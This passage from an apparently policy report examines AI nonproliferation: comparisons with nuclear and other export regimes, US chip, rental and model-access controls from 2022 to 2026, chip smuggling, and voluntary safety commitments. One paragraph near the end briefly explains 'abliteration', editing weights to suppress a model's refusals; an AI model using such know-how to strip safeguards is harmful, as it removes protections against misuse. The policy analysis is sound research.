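|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Communist states | No | No | No |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | States without full safeguards | Yes, with India excused | Yes, by consensus | Partly, since five keep their weapons |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | No country, only types of system | Rarely for large systems | Yes, by consensus | No, members keep their missiles |
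| Australia Group | No country, only suspected weapons uses | Often, with credible assurances | Yes, by consensus | Yes, because treaties ban the weapons for all members |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | No country | Each member decides | Yes, by consensus | No |
| Resolution 1540 | Non-state actors | No | No, only states take part | Yes, every state must control its own territory |

### Where the comparison with AI breaks

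Writers on AI draw mainly on the nuclear regime. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. The comparison holds for hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that advanced chips, like nuclear material, have civilian and military uses, require heavy investment, come in countable quantities and pass through a concentrated supply chain.

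Model weights have no such parallel, because once someone has downloaded the file, there is no site to inspect and suppliers can't withhold it. Hatz reports that even Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through chips, accept that releasing weights could undermine hardware controls. They add that chips, which emit no radiation, are harder to detect than uranium.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the nuclear regime is an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. They find no such input in AI. They acknowledge that one Taiwanese company dominates the production of advanced chips, but they expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually and point to large-scale smuggling today. However, a cartel can slow the spread of a technology without complete control of its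 inputs. States make enriched uranium from a fairly common metal, and A. Q. Khan sold the machinery for it, yet the suppliers still slowed the spread of the bomb. Imperfect chip controls could likewise delay the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, though probably not for as long.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, since even a crude one transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This is persuasive for economic and military competition, where a slightly better model gives a slight advantage, but less so for particular dangers. If a model can guide a novice to a working pathogen, the recipient gains little from a stronger model. The nuclear comparison may therefore suit controls against spread better than controls against a rival.

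Another difference is that private companies lead in AI and many of them profit from wide distribution, whereas governments built the first bombs and kept close control of fissile material. A supplier group of governments would bind these companies only through national law, and the Toshiba case shows how a company can deceive its own ministry. Governments also do not yet agree about the danger of AI the way they agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests the rules for genetic engineering as a possible model for AI that is easily accessible but may pose great risks.

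### Vaynman and Volpe on detection and disclosure

Most technologies have civilian uses, but states have still limited some of them. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties to explain why some technologies are easier to limit than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. When it is low, cheating is easier to hide and catching it takes closer inspection. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When it is high, inspections expose more secrets because checking one thing also reveals many others. An agreement can work only if the inspected state will tolerate enough monitoring to catch cheating. Low distinguishability raises the amount of monitoring needed, and high integration lowers the amount the state will tolerate. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead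 zone".

They tested this on 24 weapons technologies, divided into 29 periods, and their strongest evidence comes from two technologies that changed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The proposal included inspections because missiles and space rockets looked alike and used the same launch sites. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets on well-known pads, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and both sides signed limits.

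Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites served many branches of the armed forces and the economy. Bad relations cannot be the whole explanation for the failure, because the superpowers signed a missile treaty in June 1979 while the talks were stalled.

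Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to distinguish, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But it is a niche technology, and inspectors in a nuclear plant learn little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They also came to see that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

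Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because the signs of military use would be hidden in the software, and because AI is spreading through both armies and economies. An inspector with enough access to rule out a forbidden use might also learn how a country's banks, laboratories and weapons work.

The theory explains the mechanism convincingly, but it doesn't prove that an AI agreement is impossible. The 24 technologies it covers are weapons and the platforms that carry them. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely enhance other weapons, which is largely what AI does, so their forecast for AI goes beyond the cases they studied. Their coding also allows for politics to affect the outcome. They rate both chemical weapons and modern biological weapons as hard to distinguish from civilian technology, niche in the military and widespread in civilian industry, yet they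 put only the biological case in the dead zone. Chemical weapons are subject to intrusive inspections, which the chemical industry accepted after pressing for limits to protect its secrets. Biological weapons are banned without inspections, and the Soviet Union broke the ban with a secret programme that, according to Wasil and colleagues, employed over 50,000 people and stayed hidden until a scientist defected in 1989.

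The disclosure problem also depends on what the agreement covers. Suppliers can compare sales records without inspecting one another's armed forces. But if they make sales depend on safeguards, someone must check what the buyer does in its data centres, and the problem returns. It is worst for capabilities that governments want for themselves. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects neither the United States nor China to give up using AI for cyberattacks or for recruiting spies. Limits on AI help with biological weapons require less of them, since both have already renounced such weapons.

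Vaynman and Volpe's later paper, in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), proposes an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would give military AI distinct hardware or technical markers so that others could recognise it. This would address the detection problem directly, and companies might join to win government contracts. It would do little about criminals with open-weight models, who have no reason to keep the markers.

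### When one rule serves both purposes

A rule against spread can also preserve a leader's advantage. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. Only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux, in a study that Hatz reviews, concludes that Moscow saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. The NPT, by contrast, became possible once each superpower could devastate the other and both gained from stopping further spread. The Baruch Plan named no enemy and would have bound the United States too, so as written it passes two of the tests. The order of its steps still mattered, because the Soviet Union would have had to accept controls before it could be sure that the Americans would give up their weapons.

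A control meant to limit spread can become a control against a rival when the exporter doubts how the buyer will use the goods. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) traces how the United States, from the 1990s, approved exports to China for civilian users and refused those that would significantly help China's military. As Chinese companies grew closer to the state and the army, American officials lost confidence that they could tell civilian from military users, and they moved towards restrictions on the whole country. This explains why *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the October 2022 chip controls the beginnings of a de facto nonproliferation regime, while some of the analysts Kot quotes regard them as economic warfare. Kot warns that one case cannot establish the theory. If the theory is right, a sincere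 security motive can still produce a competitive restriction, because the target cannot prove that its use is civilian.

Missile controls raised the same difficulty for India's space programme. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on the Indian space agency and a Russian company that had agreed to sell it cryogenic rocket engines, which burn supercooled fuel, and the technology to make them. American officials cited the Missile Technology Control Regime. India replied that such engines take too long to fuel to be useful in missiles, and suspected the United States of protecting Western launch companies. The regime's wording was consistent with both explanations. Under the eventual compromise, Russia delivered finished engines, whose use others could observe, but withheld the technology to make them. India developed its own engine, flew it successfully in 2014 and joined the regime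 in 2016.

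## What US restrictions on chips, rented computing and models have done

The United States began by controlling AI chips and later turned to rented computing. For 18 days in June 2026 it also decided who could use two AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. Most are aimed at China, but they also affect how soon everyone else can obtain a dangerous capability.

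### Chips that fit under the limit

The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. BIS measures calculating speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. Nvidia designed the H800 for China with about the same calculating speed but slower connections, so it did not need a licence. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s.

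The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection limit from 17 November 2023 and added a limit on performance per square millimetre of chip. It also covered companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a total processing performance of 2,368, just under a new limit of 2,400. It is slow for training, but its fast memory makes it good at running models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

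Limits on individual chips raise a developer's costs without capping its total computing power, because the developer can use more of the slower chips. DeepSeek, for example, used H800s to train a model that outscored the original GPT-4.

### The diffusion rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced chips went worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three tiers. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, faced no restrictions on chip sales. China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. All other countries, including India and Switzerland, were in the middle tier.

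A country in the middle tier could import about 50,000 H100-class chips, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. A company based there could buy up to 320,000 over two years if it met security standards and became a "verified end user". Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as giving access to buyers "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations".

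The caps would not have prevented a middle-tier country from training a strong model. The lower cap of 50,000 chips would have allowed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Even 1,700 chips, at the same speed, could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, more than DeepSeek-V3 needed. The rule would mainly have concentrated the largest clusters in data centres with agreed security, where model weights would be harder to steal.

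The rule also controlled model weights directly. Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes controls on the most advanced chips "and associated model weights". The weight control applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted open-weight models and let companies from the closest allies receive closed weights without a licence. The threshold was so high that the control covered few models. Even GPT-5, released seven months later, probably fell below it.

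Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule, which American companies and several partner governments had objected to. BIS never enforced the rule, but it remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed the tiers and the control on weights. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this delay left companies to make "risk-based decisions for compliance".

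### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second, officials would now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The H200 meets both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

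The text filed with the Federal Register sets several conditions. An exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to US customers. The buyer must screen its own customers so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely, and military uses remain forbidden. An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment before it leaves. The government charges a 25 percent tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for that test.

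Under the volume condition, if American customers had bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy 500,000, enough for 15 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. None of the conditions requires the buyer to test its models for dangerous capabilities, protect their weights or refrain from publishing them. A Chinese laboratory could meet every condition, train a model on H200s and put it online for anyone to download.

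### Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company could also use American chips through a data centre abroad, but if it owned the data centre, it already needed a licence for the chips. Some exporters came to doubt this after the diffusion rule lapsed, because that rule had rewritten the relevant paragraphs. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to settle the matter. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the licence requirement, introduced in November 2023, had stayed in force. The requirement covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* gives Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates as examples of where such a subsidiary might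 be.

According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of software that foreigners used on an American server without downloading it. A Chinese laboratory could therefore legally rent, from a data centre in Malaysia, chips that Nvidia could not ship to China.

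The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap. BIS released the interim rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Only data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

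Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company whose ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule mainly affects data centres outside embargoed countries, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as covering those inside them. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the licence. Officials decide each case separately. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users.

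Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s or H200s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take about four months to train a model with the compute that DeepSeek-V3 used, and more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold would therefore hinder a Chinese company that wanted to train a leading model, but leave it enough capacity for smaller projects, including running or modifying an existing open-weight model. BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so a company could not avoid the threshold by splitting a single large training run among several sites.

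The rule's second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to pass the chips on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system. Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to get foreign factories to make advanced chips for them.

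This rule fits poorly with the H200 rule, because the US government has opened a way for Chinese laboratories to buy chips while tightening the rules on renting them. A cloud company can cut off a Chinese laboratory that rents chips in Malaysia, but nobody can cut off one that has H200s in its own building. A policy designed to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities would therefore favour rental over sale, provided the cloud company monitored how customers used the chips.

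The new rule still works by controlling the supply of hardware. Future export restrictions may have little effect on a data centre that already has all the chips it needs, although BIS maintains that a change of customers can itself require a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about earlier rental arrangements "contestable". The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis by letting it control remote access itself, without having to identify a shipment of chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 and also pending, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location and would require exporters to report diversion.

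### Deciding who may use a model

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the government, citing national security, told Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic shut both models off for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) calls the letter the most aggressive federal intervention yet against a leading AI company.

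The government used its power over exports. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so an export order can apply to a foreign engineer in California. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. Using these powers to restrict access to a closed model is legally open to question, because customers send the model prompts and receive answers but never obtain the weights, and BIS had long held that using software in this way was not an export. If the June order was lawful, BIS could apparently restrict any online service by the same method. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

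The government relaxed the order in stages. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that it let some American companies use Mythos again on 26 June. OpenAI gave one of its new models a limited release the same day. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review.

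US allies had lost access along with everyone else. The day after the letter, Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported that Europeans were calling the loss of access a "wake-up call". The European Commission responded more mildly, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reports that European and Canadian leaders were concerned that American regulators could arbitrarily cut off their countries' projects. Some renewed calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under their own control.

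Their main alternative was Chinese AI. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* quotes Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, who expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". Nobody can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded. Despite the alarm, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI under Washington's Pax Silica programme, which aims to build a supply chain for AI and chips without China. An official from the United Arab Emirates, one of the partners, thought it too early to judge the effect of the Anthropic order.

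The order delayed the spread of dangerous capabilities only briefly, if at all. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, attributes the order partly to suspicion that Chinese users could turn American models against American infrastructure. A delay of a few weeks might have given defenders time to repair some flaws, though they also lost access to the models for at least two weeks. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 in British tests of network attacks. The order also covered two of the better-guarded models in the world and could not affect the open-weight models that attackers were already using.

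### What each rule is for

Officials often justify the same rule both as a safety measure and as a way to protect the US lead in AI. The official text of the November rule refers to weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, dangers that would justify a control on any unsafe recipient. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, says the rule "will help protect America's lead in the AI race". The conditions a buyer must meet to gain access are better evidence of a rule's purpose than the reasons officials give.

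| Control | Dates | What decides access | Closer to a control against |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and 2023 chip rules | In force, with later changes | The buyer's country and its parent's headquarters | A rival |
| Diffusion rule | Issued January 2025, abandoned May 2025, rescinded November 2026 | Security standards in the middle tier, nationality for China | Spread in the middle tier, a rival at the bottom |
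| H200 rule | From 15 January 2026 | American supply, sales volume and screening of users | A rival, relaxed for trade |
| Order on two Claude models | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Nationality, until officials had completed a review | Spread, but with no published conditions |
| Remote-access licence | From 19 November 2026 | The headquarters of the customer's parent | A rival |
| Five-country licence | From 19 November 2026 | Risk of diversion, with American companies exempt | A rival, by closing transit routes |

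Of the chip controls, the diffusion rule was the closest to a nonproliferation control, because companies in most of the world could get chips by securing their data centres. It offered China no such route, and its security standards were meant to prevent theft and diversion, not to stop a buyer from publishing a dangerous model. The June order was the only control on the list that treated citizens of allies and rivals the same way. Commerce lifted it after working with the supplier, which suggests that the model's safeguards mattered, but other developers could not learn from this what safeguards would have been enough.

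A restriction adopted for competitive reasons can still slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so delaying those companies also delays the criminals and small states that download their models. This benefit lasts only as long as Chinese companies lag behind the leaders, and it would shrink if an American company published an equally strong model.

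### How many chips reached China anyway

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In the best-known estimate, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the number that reached China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The median would be enough for four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, and 10,000 would be enough for less than a third of one. Court cases establish far smaller amounts. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips.

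The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman associated with the company, helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information reports that she enabled more than $7 billion in sales to China, in an investigation advertised beside its article *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. At $30,000 a chip, $7 billion would buy about 230,000 chips, more than the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. The true number would be lower, because such deals also include servers and networking equipment.

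American officials suspect Megaspeed but have not proved their case. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had looked into the company and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. The distinction between sale and rental also matters, because under the bureau's published opinions Megaspeed could have let Chinese customers use chips that stayed in South-East Asia. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the remote-access rule the first policy response to the Megaspeed scandal. This suggests that the scandal affected the rule's timing, although officials had been preparing a rule for longer.

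Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, also got around the rules. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei's Ascend processors, because other companies placed the orders and hid that they were for Huawei. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so this was enough for about a million processors, each somewhat slower than an H100. BIS responded in January 2025 with rules that require factories to investigate their customers, and it tightened them in November 2026.

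### The case that the controls work

The strongest evidence is the distribution of computing power. Since 2022, China has received only about 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, against 72 percent for the United States, although it has the money, engineers and electricity to use much more. Before the controls took hold, China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The comparison suggests that the controls may have cut China's share by about half, although one company's revenue is only a rough guide to a country's share of world capacity, and American demand has grown very rapidly since then.

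Chinese factories have not filled the gap. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's output would equal about 5 percent of Nvidia's in total computing power in 2025, falling to 2 percent by 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster. Huawei cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Since December 2024, American rules have also restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts.

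The people under the restrictions describe them as a burden. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the ban's effect, although a founder may prefer to blame his company's difficulties on a chip shortage.

Supporters can also point out that a shortage of chips matters after training, because a company needs chips to serve customers, run experiments and operate thousands of copies of a model at once. A laboratory with a seventh of the leader's computing power might build a model almost as good and still be unable to use it on the same scale. This gives the leader a considerable advantage in a competition between two countries, but it matters less for a terrorist group, which might need only a few copies.

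### The case that they fail

Critics point out that after four years of chip controls, the best open-weight models, most of them now Chinese, trail the leaders by only about six months in general ability. The simple delay formula would give a lag of about 21 months for a developer with a seventh of the compute and nothing to copy.

Chinese laboratories' lag in cyberattack capability, the area with the most direct tests, has shortened since 2025. They made this progress through published research, better methods, rented chips and probably some distillation. Controls on chip sales had little effect on any of these.

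Weak Chinese demand for the H200 also challenges the view that access to American chips gives Washington influence. In February 2026 Nvidia reported that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China, although the US government had approved small quantities. Chinese officials had discouraged purchases and urged companies to buy domestic chips. One explanation is that the H200 is less valuable to China than American officials had assumed. Another is that Beijing accepts slower progress now in order to build its own industry, and that companies would buy many more if they could. Smuggling and foreign rentals support the second explanation, because they show that Chinese companies still want American chips.

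The controls help China's chip industry by reserving a large home market for it. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, three times the maximum total output that Kessler estimated for the company in 2025. Huawei may miss that target, and it still depends on scarce memory, but each working chip that China makes itself adds to a supply that the United States cannot withhold.

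Both sides cite sound figures, but the figures measure different things. The controls have probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have bought, but they have not kept its best models far behind. Their effect on capability is harder to establish because nobody can observe how Chinese laboratories would have done without the restrictions. Those laboratories might have matched the leaders by now, or stayed a few months behind for other reasons.

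The controls have therefore probably served their competitive purpose better than they have limited the spread of dangerous capabilities. A rival's total computing power affects how widely it can use AI in its economy and army, while the spread of a dangerous capability depends on when someone first publishes a model with that capability online. Even if the chip controls caused the entire lag of about six months, defenders would have only that long to prepare before anyone could download the same capability. No US rule now in force restricts the publication of open-weight models, and none could bind a Chinese company that publishes one.

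## Safety commitments that keep models from spreading

A developer has the most control over a model before anyone outside the company has a copy. At that stage, the developer can guard the weights, test the model, decide whether to publish it, choose who may use it and warn others about what the tests have found. Companies and governments have made promises about most of these steps in three main documents, none legally binding.

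Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists most of the large American developers, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai).

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with him. Trump called the accord morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic telling reporters it was only "a start".

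The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

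### Securing the weights

Good security prevents models from spreading through theft. Most discussions of how much security is enough use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The report sorts attackers into five classes by their resources. A company reaches a security level when it can probably stop attackers of the matching class.

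| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Rough size of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
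| 5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company, reports 38 distinct attack routes. They range from software flaws to bribery, so a company can't reach a high level of security by buying one product. It has to keep the weights on a few closely guarded systems and let very few employees copy them.

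Leading companies seem to be at about RAND security level 3, as the 2026 post *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, thought most were only finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on level 4. Both estimates are informal, and developers' own documents don't settle the question. For instance, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) points out that Google's safety framework refers to RAND levels 2 to 4 without specifying the measures for each. Level 5 is still being designed, and a first detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out in 2026.

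If these estimates are right, leading companies can stop most criminals but not a determined state. That may be tolerable for some purposes, because a state that steals a model has reasons not to share it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post, argues that level 3 suits current models, since the main worry is criminals who steal weights and then publish them. It also argues that real assurance would take level 5, but that even a careful company should not go that far alone while less careful competitors are pressing it to move quickly. This is a good reason for a shared standard, which would spread the cost of security across competitors.

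None of the three documents sets such a standard. The Seoul signatories promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased weights, but did not specify a level of security. The Paris Call has no clause on theft, and none of the four layers of control in the White House Accord deals specifically with it.

Training methods are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to them and identifies 44 attack routes, some as simple as a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Secrecy also does little to stop others from rediscovering a method. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

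### Testing before release

Testing does not by itself stop models from spreading, but developers need it to know which models to guard or withhold. They have to test an open-weight model before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Testers should also train the model to stop refusing requests before measuring what it can do, because some recipients will remove its refusals too.

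In Seoul, the companies committed to assess risks before deployment and to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless mitigated. The White House Accord adds outside auditors, who are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Auditors can do that without measuring what the model could do if stolen. Under the Paris Call, developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable room to refuse.

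The US government also tests models under separate voluntary arrangements. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In June Trump ordered officials to write a framework for such reviews. They finished it by 1 August, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. In September a coalition that included ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, asked Trump to release it. Foreign developers can't adopt the framework without seeing it, which limits how far American testing practice can spread.

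Governments have their own network for this work, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It grew out of a 2024 agreement between ten countries and the European Union, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model and how the network ran a pilot exercise using British and Singaporean testing software. The Paris signatories want the network to make evaluation results "more comparable and accessible" across regions.

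The network can't require a company to submit a model or stop a release, and China is not a member. CAISI could download and test GLM-5.2's published weights, for example, but by then the result could not affect Z.ai's decision to publish them.

### Withholding weights above a threshold

The strongest commitment in the three documents applies when safeguards cannot keep a model's risk below the threshold. In that case, the Seoul signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". If applied to open-weight models, this commitment would close off the cheapest way to obtain dangerous capabilities.

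Each company sets its own threshold. Z.ai signed the commitments in Seoul, and in 2026 it published GLM-5.3, which can turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks. Outsiders would need to see Z.ai's threshold to judge whether that broke its promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American evaluation group METR, covers the policies of 12 developers, but not Z.ai's.

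To fill this gap, 27 countries also agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two and a half years later, the Paris Call contained no shared thresholds.

The Paris developers only "acknowledge the risk" that users will remove safeguards from open-weight models, including by "abliteration". This means finding the pattern of activity inside the network that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights to suppress it. The developers also affirm the benefits of open-weight models, and the clause does not oblige them to withhold any. Hugging Face, the best-known website for downloading such models, signed too. A host could help by agreeing to delay posting untested models, although a determined publisher would find another site.

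A workable threshold would need a specific test and a score. Signatories could agree to withhold any model that takes over AISI's simulated company network in half of its attempts, which Kimi K3 did in one in ten. They would also need to decide what happens once someone outside the agreement publishes a model that passes, because withholding an equally capable model would then lose them customers while protecting hardly anyone.

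### Customers, distillers and warnings

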